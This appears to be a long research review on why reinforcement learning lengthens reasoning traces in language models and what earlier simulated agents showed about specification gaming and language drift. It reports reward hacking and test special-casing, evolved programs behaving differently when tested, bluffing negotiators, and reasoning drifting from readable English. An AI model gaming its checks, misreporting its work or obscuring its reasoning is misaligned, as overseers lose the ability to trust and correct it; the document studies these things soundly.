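Outcome rewards will favour longer reasoning if it solves more problems. When DeepSeek doubled R1-Zero's length limit, accuracy and length jumped together, which fits this explanation. Shortening the reasoning is a more direct test. *Learn to Reason Efficiently* trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with a limit of 8,192 tokens, counting any longer attempt as wrong. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell from 28.9% to 24.8%, and with a limit of 4,096 tokens it fell to 19.2%. The losses were smaller on MATH500, where 15% of attempts had exceeded 8,192 tokens, compared with more than 75% on the AIME.

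Wu and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model shows the same contrast. The version that lost no accuracy on MATH-500 dropped from 72.4% to 65.3% on the 2024 AIME, so at least some of the length is useful on hard problems.

Within a benchmark, though, wrong answers are usually longer than right ones. In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) found that the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 3,518 tokens when it was right on MATH500 and 11,519 when it was wrong. Phi-4, which isn't a reasoning model, averaged 529 and 1,107. They suggest that a model sometimes gets stuck, for example in endless repetition, and is then unlikely to recover, and that each extra token is another chance to get stuck.

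Hard questions produce both long answers and wrong ones, so these averages don't show that length causes errors. Comparing attempts at the same question is fairer. The training method in *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) sorts the attempts at each question by length and compares the accuracy of the longer and shorter halves. It then rewards extra length on questions where the longer half did better and brevity where the shorter half did.

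The clearest case of useless length comes from a model that its developers had not yet trained with reinforcement learning. In the *Hermes 4 Technical Report*, Teknium, Jin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on samples of at most about 16,000 tokens. On a set of coding problems, the model then hit its 40,960-token limit 60% of the time. The team taught it to stop reasoning at 30,000 tokens and answer, by training it only on the tokens that end the reasoning and the reply. Its coding score rose from 28.6% to 42.5%. Its score barely changed on the 2024 AIME (55.0% to 55.4%), where 28.2% of attempts had hit the limit, and fell slightly on the 2025 AIME (48.7% to 46.8%).

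The model could often have answered the coding problems much earlier, but it kept reasoning. The usefulness of long reasoning can explain, up to a point, why traces grow on hard problems, but not why a model doubts itself over 1 + 1.

### The length bias in GRPO

Some of the growth may come from a flaw in the training formula. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, but it then averages the token terms over the length of the answer. Leaving aside clipping and the penalty for drifting from the reference model, each token's weight in the update is:

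weight per token = advantage / number of tokens in the answer

Take the earlier example in which 4 of 16 answers are correct, so that correct answers have an advantage of +1.73 and wrong ones −0.58:

| Answer | Weight per token at 200 tokens | Weight per token at 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.0087 | +0.00087 |
| Wrong | −0.0029 | −0.00029 |

Each token of a 2,000-token wrong answer gets a tenth of the penalty that each token of a 200-token wrong answer gets. Training therefore discourages short wrong answers much more strongly than long ones. It also favours short correct answers, because each token of a 200-token correct answer gets ten times the reinforcement of each token of a 2,000-token one. Over many updates, wrong answers should get longer and correct answers shorter.

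Liu and colleagues, who had found self-reflection in R1-Zero's base model, identified this bias and proposed a corrected version called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"). It divides by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens, instead of the answer's own length. It also no longer divides the advantage by the standard deviation. In the example, each token in a wrong answer has the same weight at either length, so the longer answer gets ten times the total penalty.

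Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on MATH questions, once with ordinary GRPO and once with Dr. GRPO. At first, answers grew longer in both runs as the reward rose. Under ordinary GRPO they kept growing even after the reward began to improve more slowly, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth. On the test benchmarks, the model trained with Dr. GRPO gave substantially shorter wrong answers and was about as accurate. Liu and colleagues published these results as plots, without exact figures. Dr. GRPO changes two parts of the formula at once, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length.

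Other experiments, however, support the same conclusion. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that GRPO's averaging made wrong answers much longer than correct ones in a small Qwen3 model. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) compares GRPO with a related algorithm, GSPO, on a Qwen model that handles images and text, changing only the training formula. Answers grew longer under GRPO and shorter under GSPO. A developer could easily mistake these changes in length for changes in how hard the model had learned to think.

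The flaw is also older than GRPO. PPO's definition doesn't divide by length, but Liu and colleagues found that all five open-source PPO programs they examined do. They suspect programmers carried the division over from pretraining code, where it is harmless because the text comes in blocks of fixed length.

This explanation fits R1-Zero less well. If the bias were the main cause, its wrong answers should have grown much more than its correct ones, but Liu and colleagues found that both grew about eightfold. The comparison isn't clean, because R1-Zero also solved harder questions than its base model could, and those need longer answers. Still, correct answers didn't get shorter, so either something else must have lengthened them or the habit of writing at length must have spread from the wrong answers.

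### Two ways to count the pressure to stop

Fatemi and colleagues think Liu and colleagues' argument is incomplete. In a longer answer, each token's weight is divided by a larger number, but there are also more tokens to add up. In the example, the token weights of a wrong answer sum to −0.58 whether it has 200 tokens or 2,000.

Their own argument is that the token ending a wrong answer has a negative advantage, so training makes the model less likely to stop at that point, while training on a correct answer makes stopping more likely. This leads to the same prediction of longer wrong answers and shorter correct ones.

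*Cliff* (2026) reaches a different conclusion by also counting the tokens before the last one. Wherever the model continued, it could have stopped, and in a wrong answer training discourages those decisions to continue as well. Suppose a group has eight correct answers of 500 tokens and eight wrong ones of 1,500, with advantages of +1 and −1. If every token counts equally, the net push is:

(8 × 500) − (8 × 1,500) = −8,000

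The negative result means that training pushes answers to become shorter. By this reasoning, GRPO lengthens answers only when the correct ones are longer than the wrong ones.

The two predictions are easier to reconcile once the sum includes the division by length. Each answer then counts once, whatever its length, so the total is 8 − 8 = 0. If wrong answers are longer, as they usually are, dividing by length removes a push towards shorter answers that would otherwise be part of training. This would explain why Dr. GRPO, which restores that push, mainly shortened the wrong answers.

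### The same problem in PPO

Fatemi and colleagues make a related argument about PPO. PPO uses its second network's estimates of an answer's prospects to calculate a separate advantage for each token. A setting called λ, often 0.95, controls how far the final reward reaches back. At that setting its influence shrinks by 5% with each token before the end. Across a long answer, the influences add up to about 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 times the reward, however many tokens there are. If the program then averages over the answer's T tokens, and the network's estimates change little from one token to the next, the loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce) is roughly:

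average loss ≈ −R / (T × (1 − λ))

R is the final reward minus the network's last estimate. If R is −0.5, the loss is 0.05 for an answer of 200 tokens and 0.005 for one of 2,000, so a long failure is penalised less than a short one. If R is positive, short answers have the lower loss.

This argument also depends on averaging the loss over the answer's length, a step that Liu and colleagues found in the programs but not in PPO's definition. Without it, the loss would be about 10 at either length. The two teams disagree about GRPO, but they seem to have found the same flaw for PPO.

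To test the argument, Fatemi and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with PPO on four olympiad problems, chosen because the model never solved them. Every attempt earned −0.5. The loss fell as the answers grew longer, and they call this direct evidence that reducing the loss drives the growth. I think that's too strong, because the formula divides by length, so longer answers would have lowered the loss whatever caused them. The growth itself is more interesting because there were no successes to reinforce, so the model can't have learned that longer reasoning works.

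GRPO behaved differently on unsolvable problems. Every advantage was zero, so only the penalty for drifting from the reference model remained. In that run, the shortest answers shrank to almost nothing.

### Spillover from hard problems to easy ones

None of this explains why a model would write more on questions it already answers correctly every time. GRPO gives every attempt at such a question an advantage of zero, so those attempts don't push the model toward longer or shorter answers.

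Wu and colleagues collected questions of this kind at the start of a GRPO run and measured the length of the model's answers as training went on. The answers grew longer anyway, both on training questions and on questions the model hadn't trained on. The pressure toward longer answers must have come from other questions, since the same parameters produce all the answers.

The team also tracked words that signal hesitation or checking, such as "however" and "wait". These became more common on both hard test problems, which the model solved less than 60% of the time, and easy ones, which it always solved, though the increase was larger on the hard problems. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model learns to hesitate on problems where it helps, then does so on other problems too. Each "wait" tends to start another stretch of reasoning, so a few extra can make an answer much longer.

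This is good evidence of spillover, but it doesn't establish which habit spread. The team's version of GRPO divided by answer length, a bias that could have lengthened wrong answers to hard questions, and that habit could have spread too. Repeating the experiment with Dr. GRPO would help show whether the habit was useful but applied in the wrong place, or was never useful.

The effect can occur without outcome rewards. When Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the same starting model on examples instead, its answers to the easy questions still grew longer. Hermes 4 also became extremely long-winded through fine-tuning alone. A model that imitates long traces can evidently learn to write at length without learning when to stop.

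Wu and colleagues' remedy applies only to questions where every attempt is correct. It truncates any answer that exceeds the group's average length by more than three standard deviations, then scores it again. Suppose 31 correct answers have 500 tokens each and another has 3,000. The cut-off is about 1,883 tokens, so the long answer loses its final result and is scored as wrong. As the only failure among 32 attempts, it gets an advantage of about −5.57, while each of the others gets +0.18. This is why the method can have a large effect while truncating only about 0.5% of answers.

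With a limit of about 8,000 tokens during training, the method raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 30.0% to 52.2% and cut its average answer length from 15,498 tokens to 5,151. Some of the gain comes from more reinforcement learning, since DeepScaleR-Preview, another team's further-trained version of the same model, scored 40.3% with 9,430 tokens.

### When reinforcement learning shortens the reasoning

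GRPO doesn't always make traces longer. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on roughly 40,000 questions about sound recordings. With plain GRPO, which rewarded only correct answers and the required format, the model's reasoning shrank almost to nothing, but its accuracy on one audio benchmark rose from 65.2% to 75.2%.

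Yu and colleagues point out that a model can answer some audio questions from accurate hearing alone. If brief replies are right as often as long ones, the reward doesn't encourage long reasoning, and GRPO's division by length favours brief replies. When the team added a reward for meeting written standards of good reasoning, they had the opposite problem. The model could meet more of the standards by writing more, so they had to add a penalty for length.

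The *Step-Audio-R1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a milder decline. Without a format reward, an audio model's reasoning fell from about 3,000 tokens to under 1,500. The team found that full reasoning improved accuracy, so the shorter traces were a loss for this model. A format reward prevented the decline here, but not in Yu and colleagues' run.

Text models can shorten their answers too. In *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), GRPO runs on one model ended with average answers of 652 to 2,264 tokens, depending on the random seed for the training data. The limit was 10,240 tokens, so it left room for much longer answers. Even runs that end with long traces often begin by shortening them, according to work that Hu and colleagues review.

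These cases show that outcome rewards do not always produce long, doubt-filled reasoning. The direction of change seems to depend on whether extra reasoning helps on the training tasks, how often the model fails, how the training program averages the loss, and how the model wrote before training. Chance evidently matters too.

### Penalising length

Developers can discourage long traces directly. LASER gives correct answers a bonus if they are shorter than a target length. In one version, the target depends on how hard the question is for the model, and long wrong answers get a milder penalty to allow exploration.

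While that version trained, the LASER team had a language model label the reasoning behaviours in its attempts at AIME problems. Backtracking fell from over 30% of the labelled behaviours to just above 10%. The shares of checking and of listing possibilities stayed about the same, and that of setting subgoals rose slightly. Here are the results for this version and some cruder methods, all on the same 1.5-billion-parameter model:

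| Training | AIME accuracy | MATH500 accuracy | Average tokens, four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 83.9% | 10,177 |
| Limit of 8,192 tokens | 24.8% | 81.8% | 2,915 |
| Limit of 4,096 tokens | 19.2% | 77.7% | 1,646 |
| Bonus for being shorter than other correct attempts | 30.2% | 74.4% | 2,798 |
| LASER with targets set by difficulty | 31.5% | 83.9% | 3,092 |

With LASER, most of the model's backtracking disappeared and its traces became more than two-thirds shorter, yet it was slightly more accurate on the AIME and no worse on MATH500. Much of the backtracking was evidently unnecessary. A 32-billion-parameter model benefited less. Its traces became 38% shorter, but its average accuracy fell from about 81.0% to 79.8%.

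The fourth row of the table is a case of reward hacking. The LASER team found that models could exploit this kind of bonus by answering simple questions too briefly. Early in training, the total reward rose while accuracy fell.

A fixed length penalty has similar problems. In *Step-GRPO* (2026), accuracy fell from about 82% to 74% as a fixed penalty shortened the answers. The paper's proposed method penalises an answer only if it is longer than others in its group. This cut the reasoning from about 9,000 tokens to 4,000 with no visible loss of accuracy.

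Penalising the length of wrong answers is especially risky. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) reports runs in which reasoning on MATH-500 collapsed to below 500 tokens and accuracy dropped too. The way GRPO calculates advantages may explain this. If every attempt at a hard question is wrong, their rewards differ only because of length, so even a tiny penalty gives the shortest attempt a full-sized advantage, just as DeepSeek's language reward did for purely English traces. The model then learns to stop early on the problems that need more work. Rewarding brevity only in correct answers removes this incentive, but one run that used this method also collapsed.

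### Is the doubt informative?

Most reflection in reasoning traces only confirms the answer the model has already reached, so a phrase like "wait, let me double-check" usually doesn't mean that the model has noticed a mistake. *First Try Matters*, a 2025 study by Kang and colleagues cited in a survey by Hu and colleagues, found this pattern, but also found that training on traces with more reflection made the model's first answer more accurate. Re-checking may therefore be useful in training data even when it adds little to an individual trace. The survey also cites opposing work, which argues that reflection keeps reasoning from breaking down.

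Some of the doubt is informative. OLMo-3 wrote "wait" much more often after an inserted error than after correct steps, and very long traces are more likely to end in a wrong answer. But if hesitation spills over more and more into questions that the model always gets right, it becomes a worse guide to whether the model has made a mistake.

A model may have better information about whether its answer is correct than it expresses in its reasoning trace. According to studies in Hu and colleagues' survey, researchers can partly predict correctness from a model's internal activity. The models don't reliably use this signal to decide when to stop checking.

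The final answer tends to show too little doubt. Hu and colleagues report studies in which reinforcement learning made models less willing to decline a question, even one with no answer. We would expect this when only correct answers are rewarded. If a model makes 16 attempts at a question it can only guess at, and one guess is right, that guess gets an advantage of +3.87, while each wrong guess or "I don't know" gets −0.26. Admitting ignorance never gets a positive advantage, but doubt within the trace is not penalised as long as the answer is right, so the same reward can produce a hesitant trace and a confident answer.

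Models show both faults when a question is missing a premise. In one study that the survey describes, models noticed the gap early, which was a good reason for doubt. Instead of simply pointing it out, they kept speculating about what the user might have meant.

Giving partial credit for "I don't know" would reduce the incentive to guess. If it earned 0.2, while correct and wrong answers still earned 1 and 0, guessing would earn more on average only when the model had more than a 20% chance of being right.

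## What had simulated agents taught about unplanned behaviour?

Before anyone trained language models to reason, researchers gave simple rewards to simulated creatures, game players and small conversational programs, and often got behaviour they hadn't designed. These agents were much simpler than language models, and the researchers had usually built the reward, the surroundings and every action an agent could take.

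### Complex skill from a simple reward

Researchers usually designed rewards for simulated walking with care, because a slightly different reward could produce a very different movement. In *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, Heess, TB and colleagues (2017) kept the reward simple and varied the surroundings instead. They trained a two-legged walker, a four-legged body and a humanoid with 21 controllable joints. The reward was mostly for forward speed, with smaller terms for things like effort and staying upright. Each attempt took place on a newly generated course of hurdles, gaps, walls or platforms.

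The bodies learned to jump, crouch and turn, although the reward mentioned none of these. The two-legged walker cleared hurdles nearly as tall as itself. Nobody designed the jumping, but it was predictable because the team had put hurdles in the walker's way. Surroundings can shape behaviour that the reward doesn't specify. A body that can't jump makes no progress past a hurdle, so rewarding progress also rewards jumping.

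A simulated body has to clear its first hurdle by accident, which almost never happens if every hurdle is tall. The walker learned faster on courses where the hurdles rose gradually than on courses that mixed high and low ones. Reinforcement learning on language models also depends on the model first succeeding by chance.

The humanoid's results varied considerably between training runs with identical settings. In some runs it learned faster or ended up performing better, but some differences in gait were unrelated to performance. A reward for speed doesn't specify a gait, so chance can determine which of several equally fast gaits the humanoid learns.

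In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues made the environment more demanding by adding opponents. Their agents played hide-and-seek in a simulated arena with movable boxes and ramps. At each moment, the hiders earned +1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers earned the opposite. Neither team was rewarded directly for using the boxes or ramps. The seekers couldn't move during the first 40% of each game, giving the hiders time to prepare.

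After about 25 million games, the hiders were building forts by pushing boxes together and locking them in place. The seekers took another 75 million games to learn to climb in with ramps, but the hiders took only 10 million more to start locking the ramps away at the edge of the arena. The team thought this would be the last stage, but by about 380 million games the seekers were using a locked ramp to climb onto a box and then riding the box to the fort. The hiders responded by locking every box before they built anything.

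Quanta Magazine reports that the researchers had predicted the chasing and the forts but not this "box surfing". It was possible because an agent could push itself along even when it wasn't on the ground, and a box it was holding moved with it. The team had written that rule but hadn't realised what it allowed. Knowing all the rules of a simulation therefore doesn't guarantee knowing which strategies they permit. Agents also exploited inaccuracies in the simulated physics, and some hiders ran out of the arena, shielding themselves with boxes.

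The progression was fairly robust, appearing in three independent runs, but it depended on the set-up. With less random variation in the arena, fewer stages appeared, and with much smaller training batches the agents never reached the stage of locking the ramps away. The researchers could therefore describe the conditions for box surfing quite well after they had seen it, which is much easier than predicting it.

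### Gaps between the reward and the intention

The best-known case of an agent exploiting its reward comes from the boat-racing game CoastRunners, described by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, and OpenAI's researchers assumed that the score would reflect how well the agent raced. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and keep hitting the same three targets as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent scored 20% more on average than human players.

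The targets were meant to reward progress towards the finish, but DeepMind (2020) points out that such intermediate rewards can change which behaviour is best. A designer can prevent this by giving every position a value and rewarding the agent only for the change in value as it moves. Moving from a position worth 3 to one worth 5 earns 2 points, and going back loses 2, so circling earns nothing overall. With an outcome reward for finishing the race, circling in the lagoon would also have earned nothing. But DeepMind adds that even the final outcome can be hard to specify accurately, and a coding task with incomplete tests has this problem.

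By 2018 there were enough such cases for the AI researcher Victoria Krakovna to compile a master list, which she announced in *Specification gaming examples in AI*. The list includes solutions that satisfy the stated objective but not the designer's intention, and excludes those that are merely poor. This distinction later proved difficult to apply to programs written by language models. The list is mainly useful for showing that the problem occurs across many kinds of agents and tasks. It can't show how often training produces exploits, because nobody submits the runs without them.

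*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) has the same limitation, since its 32 anecdotes were chosen from 90 submissions. Its cases come from evolutionary algorithms, which score a population of candidates, copy the best ones with random changes, and repeat. Like reinforcement learning, these algorithms select by score, regardless of how a candidate earned it.

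In 1994, Karl Sims tried to evolve virtual creatures that could move across the ground, and scored them by their average speed over ten seconds. The creatures became tall and rigid and just fell over. Peter Krcah's later attempt to evolve jumping showed that fixing one flaw in a measure can expose another. When he measured how high a creature's centre of gravity rose, some creatures turned into tall towers that didn't move. He then measured how high the block that started lowest rose above the ground, and evolution produced a creature with a heavy head on a long pole that fell head first and swung its foot into the air.

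### Programs that passed tests without fixing anything

The closest precedent in the collection for special-casing tests is GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by evolution. It makes random changes to a program and favours the versions that pass the most tests.

In one experiment, GenProg had to repair a program that sometimes failed to sort lists of numbers. The tests checked whether the output was in order, so a version that always returned an empty list passed, because an empty list has nothing out of order. In another experiment, the tests compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. One program deleted those files, and with nothing left to compare, the tests gave perfect scores to it and the others in the population. When researchers limited how much processor time a program could use, GenProg produced programs that slept forever.

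These cases resemble the behaviour of coding models much more than a falling tower does. GenProg started from human-written code, and its score came from tests that people had written with human programmers in mind. A person asked to repair a sorting program would be unlikely to think of returning nothing, so the test's author had no reason to rule it out. A test suite designed to catch honest mistakes may therefore be a poor defence against a search for any program that passes.

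The resemblance has limits. The empty list passed because the test checked only one property of the output, and a test that also compared the contents would have rejected it. A program with hard-coded answers can pass even that stricter test if the inputs are known.

Self-copying programs in an experiment by Charles Ofria evolved to behave differently in tests than in normal use. Ofria wanted to stop mutations from making the programs copy themselves faster. He measured each mutant in a separate test environment and removed those that copied faster than their parents, but copying rates eventually rose anyway. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received them. After Ofria made the inputs match the normal ones, some programs used their faster method only part of the time, so they passed some of the tests. He solved the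 problem by tracking copying rates in the normal environment. The programs were too simple to understand that they were being tested, so selection alone can produce behaviour that looks like deliberate evasion.

Lehman and colleagues ask readers to allow for hindsight bias. The same caution applies to anyone who reads about GenProg today and concludes that special-casing the tests was bound to happen.

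### When more capable agents behave worse

Anecdotes also don't show when exploitation begins. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied this by writing nine deliberately flawed rewards for four simulations: highway traffic, a pandemic, a diabetic patient's blood glucose, and an Atari game. They trained agents on the flawed rewards and evaluated them with a "true" reward that described the intended goal. They also varied the size of the agents' neural networks by factors of 100 to 10,000.

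For five of the nine flawed rewards, larger networks scored lower on the true reward. In four of those five cases, the score dropped abruptly above a certain network size, where a different behaviour appeared.

In one traffic simulation, the goal was to shorten journeys, but the reward was the average speed of all the cars. Smaller networks learned to merge onto the highway, slowing the other cars slightly. Larger ones stopped the merging car on the ramp. Suppose ten cars are on the highway and one is waiting to join. If it merges and all eleven slow to 25 metres per second, the average is 25. If it stays on the ramp and the others continue at 30, the average is 300/11, or about 27.3, so the reward is higher even though one car never finishes its journey.

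Acceptable behaviour from a weaker agent is therefore weak evidence that a stronger one trained on the same reward will behave acceptably. Pan and colleagues conclude that extrapolating from observed trends won't catch every case. A flawed reward can also look sound for a long time. In most of their tasks, the flawed and true rewards were positively correlated, even for trained agents. Automatic detectors that compared an agent's actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent each did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task.

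Only two of the four simulations produced abrupt changes, and three of those changes were in the traffic simulation. Some of the declines also depend on what the researchers chose to count. In the pandemic simulation, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. It did worse only because the true reward included the political damage from acting before the public could see a threat, and a health ministry might well have preferred its policy.

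These changes were also differences between separately trained agents of different sizes. When OpenAI's coding model found a way to end its tests early, the shortcut spread within a single training run. Both changes are abrupt, but the differences between agents depend on what each agent can learn, while the spread of a shortcut during training depends on when the model happens to find it.

### Language that drifts when only success counts

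The simulated agents most like reasoning models were those that had to talk to each other. In 2017, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues trained agents at Facebook to bargain over books, hats and balls (*Deal or No Deal?*). Each agent had private values for the items and scored the total value of what it got, up to 10 points, or nothing if the two failed to agree.

The agents first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people, then practised against each other with the points as the reward. When the researchers updated both agents, their messages moved away from human language. Language Log's *balls have zero to me to me to me to me* reproduced an exchange in which one agent wrote "balls have zero to me" and then kept repeating "to me". IBTimes UK's *Facebook shuts down AI experiment* quoted Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, saying that agents will "invent codewords for themselves". The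 headline was misleading, because Facebook had only decided to require plain English, as the fact-checking site BOOM explained. The surviving lines don't establish whether the repetitions conveyed anything to the other agent.

To prevent the drift, Lewis and colleagues stopped updating one of the agents and trained the other with one round of imitation after every four rounds of reward. The trained agent averaged 7.1 points to its partner's 4.2, and its language stayed close to the human examples. The goal-driven agents also learned to bluff by showing interest in a worthless item and later giving it up as a concession. People in the example dialogues were generally honest, so imitation alone would rarely have produced this tactic.

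Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, measured drift more exactly. One agent translated French into English, and a second translated that English into German. Both had learned from human translations beforehand. The first agent's reward depended only on how well the second could produce the right German. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure how closely a translation matches a human one:

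| Training | English message | Final German |
|---|---|---|
| Human translations only | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Further training for the second agent only | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Further training for both | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both, with a reward for fluent English | 23.60 | 27.67 |
| Both, with rewards for fluency and for matching a picture | 24.75 | 28.08 |

When both agents trained freely, the German improved while the English score fell by more than half. Most of that improvement didn't require the English to drift, since training the second agent alone raised the German score from 16.30 to 22.37. The two runs with extra rewards kept much more of the English and also produced better German, so in this experiment, at least, keeping human language helped with the task.

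The messages also became far too long because the first agent had no incentive to stop. It tended to repeat the same word, so Lee and colleagues had to limit the length. Seven years later, researchers were still arguing about a similar lack of pressure to stop in GRPO.

Rewarding fluency doesn't guarantee that a message keeps its meaning. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020) separates structural drift, in which sentences become ungrammatical, from semantic drift, in which they no longer match what they are supposed to describe. *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (2023), a review of the field, describes a third form, pragmatic drift, in which the speaker and listener adapt to each other until a message means one thing to them and another to a human reader. A reasoning model writes and reads its own trace, so the writer and reader change together. OpenAI's o3 may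 have drifted in a similar way when it used "watchers" for whatever might be grading it.

The common lesson is that rewarding agents only for success does little to keep their language human. But researchers can counteract this drift, often with little effort. In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) repeatedly copied an agent, trained the copy on the task for a while, and had the original imitate the copy. This reduced drift and improved results on the task.

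In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove that outcome rewards set no upper limit on how far a language model's language can drift, whereas fine-tuning on a fixed set of examples does. They also prove that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model could achieve, and they infer that developers can't keep frontier models' reasoning traces readable without losing performance.

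The second proof depends on a very broad definition of drift:

drift = average over prompts of KL(human text ‖ model text)

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it covers the final answer as well as the trace, so a model that makes fewer mistakes than people counts as having drifted. Suppose people answer a question correctly 90% of the time, and a model writes exactly as they do except in how often it is right. Its drift is 0 at 90% accuracy, about 0.37 at 99.9%, and about 1.06 at 99.9999%. Drift grows without limit as accuracy approaches 100%.

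Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the answers alone can produce this effect, but reply that on a task people usually fail, a model with human-like traces would have to give a right answer after faulty reasoning, so the traces would no longer mean what they appear to mean. But the model could also write correct reasoning in ordinary English, which anyone could read even though it would differ from what most people write about the task. The proof therefore doesn't establish that readable traces reduce accuracy, and the translation agents did better with constraints on their English.

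In experiments, reinforcement learning produced more drift than fine-tuning on tasks the base model couldn't already do, and separate runs from the same model and data developed different habits. We would expect this if the reward doesn't constrain the wording and chance determines it, as chance did with the humanoid's gaits.

### Random and human starting points

Most of the simulated agents began with random behaviour. If a walker starts by moving its joints at random, any organised movement it makes later must come from the reward, its body and its surroundings. A language model, by contrast, starts with habits learned from human text, so it may already switch languages, write "wait" or special-case a test before reinforcement learning starts.

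This difference makes the hurdle and fort experiments weaker evidence about language models. They showed that a simple reward can build a complex skill from scratch, but a complex skill in a language model may be a human habit that training has made more common.

Pretraining also changes how long discovery takes. The seekers needed about 380 million games to reach box surfing, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero produced about 5.3 million answers in its whole training run. A game and an answer aren't equivalent, but a model that has read millions of programs doesn't have to discover the idea of returning a stored value by chance.

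Language models' exploits should look different from those of simulated agents too. Random search found twitching limbs and programs that slept forever. A language model is more likely to try shortcuts that people have written down, such as a placeholder function or a commented special case. It may still find strange exploits, but the simulated agents are a poor guide to how common these will be.

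The lesson about gaps between reward and intention should apply almost unchanged to reasoning models, because those gaps depend on what the reward can distinguish, not on whether a shortcut came from random search or human text. OpenAI suggested in 2016 that learning from human demonstrations could prevent cases like the boat's, because most people would try to finish the race. That is reasonable if the agent only imitates. But reasoning models imitate first and are then trained for reward, and the human code they learned from contains plenty of shortcuts.

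The lesson about language also holds up well, because the negotiating and translating agents had started from human language. Agents that invent a language from scratch are less relevant. Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, found that agents earned nearly perfect rewards with most such languages, but people couldn't understand them, as expected when nothing ties a language to human usage. The agents that started from human language were still small networks with far less pretraining than a modern language model, so they can't show how quickly a large model's language will drift.

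The abrupt changes that Pan and colleagues found are the hardest results to apply to language models. The network sizes at which their agents changed behaviour are irrelevant to language models, but their warning against judging a stronger agent by a weaker one holds even when training doesn't start from a randomly initialised network. Pretraining could even make the problem begin earlier, since a larger language model may have learned more shortcuts before it receives any reward.

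## Did anyone predict the four behaviours, and did earlier lessons help?

Of the four behaviours, researchers best predicted the special-casing of tests, because they had warned for years that models would learn to exploit weak rewards. At least one person foresaw that rewarding correct answers would make written reasoning less like ordinary language. OpenAI's researchers had hoped for self-verification, though one of them doubted he would ever see it. Nobody seems to have predicted verbose hedging.

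A forecast has to predate the first reports of a behaviour, which all appeared within about six months. OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024 (Willison, 2024, *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*), and the announcement already described the model correcting its own mistakes. An early study of overlong reasoning followed before the end of the year. In mid-January 2025, Fudzilla's *OpenAI thinks in different languages* (2025) reported that o1 sometimes reasoned in Chinese or Persian, and DeepSeek described R1-Zero's language mixing the same month. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote about special-casing and related shortcuts in February and March. Developers probably saw each behaviour some time before they published it, so an early statement from their own researchers may describe something they had already seen.

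### Would models stop reasoning in English?

In September 2024, the month of o1's release, Andrej Karpathy said that models would stop reasoning in English once developers did the reinforcement learning properly. This is probably the best-known prediction of language mixing, and it came about four months before the reports of it in o1.

Karpathy was roughly right about the kind of behaviour but wrong about its form, because English didn't disappear from the traces. QwQ-32B-Preview mostly switched from Chinese into English, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that English remained its preferred language for reasoning. The remark is also impossible to disprove, because if a model keeps reasoning in English, a believer can always conclude that its developer didn't do the training properly.

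A month earlier, Karpathy had criticised preference training. In remarks that Willison (2024) reproduced, he called the reward model "just a vibe check", a stand-in for solving the problem that a language model soon learns to game. He drew a comparison with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, according to The Decoder's *AI researcher says that ChatGPT's secret ingredient may be holding back LLM*. If AlphaGo's developers had used preferences, people would have made about 100,000 comparisons between board positions, and the program would have learned to reach positions that looked good to them, whether or not it won. When a program is trained simply to win, its success doesn't depend on human approval. The September remark fits this criticism, although Karpathy may have had other reasons for it.

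A discussion two years earlier produced a more exact forecast. On 3 August 2022, Tamera Lanham, an engineer who had moved into AI safety research, proposed making language models write out their reasoning and using that reasoning to oversee them. Researchers then mostly got step-by-step reasoning by asking for it in the prompt. Lanham wanted tests of whether the written steps produced the answer, models that depended on those steps, and automatic checks that would block an action if the reasoning behind it was unacceptable.

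One reader replied that if developers trained a model on whether its conclusions were correct, the meaning of its reasoning would drift from human language. The model would gain by packing more information into each token and expressing ideas that people don't normally put into words. The reader added that penalising departures from human text might preserve only the appearance of human reasoning. The exchange seems to date from soon after the proposal, since another reader recommended work on an agent built with GPT-3.

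In this reply, the reader named both a kind of behaviour and its main condition, a reward for correct conclusions. The reader's explanation has held up less well. Some English words do save tokens, but DeepSeek-V3.2's shorthand didn't, and many language switches made no difference to the answer. The reader also expected meanings to drift and didn't mention changes of language, so the reply is a better forecast of o3's use of "watchers" than of R1-Zero's use of Chinese.

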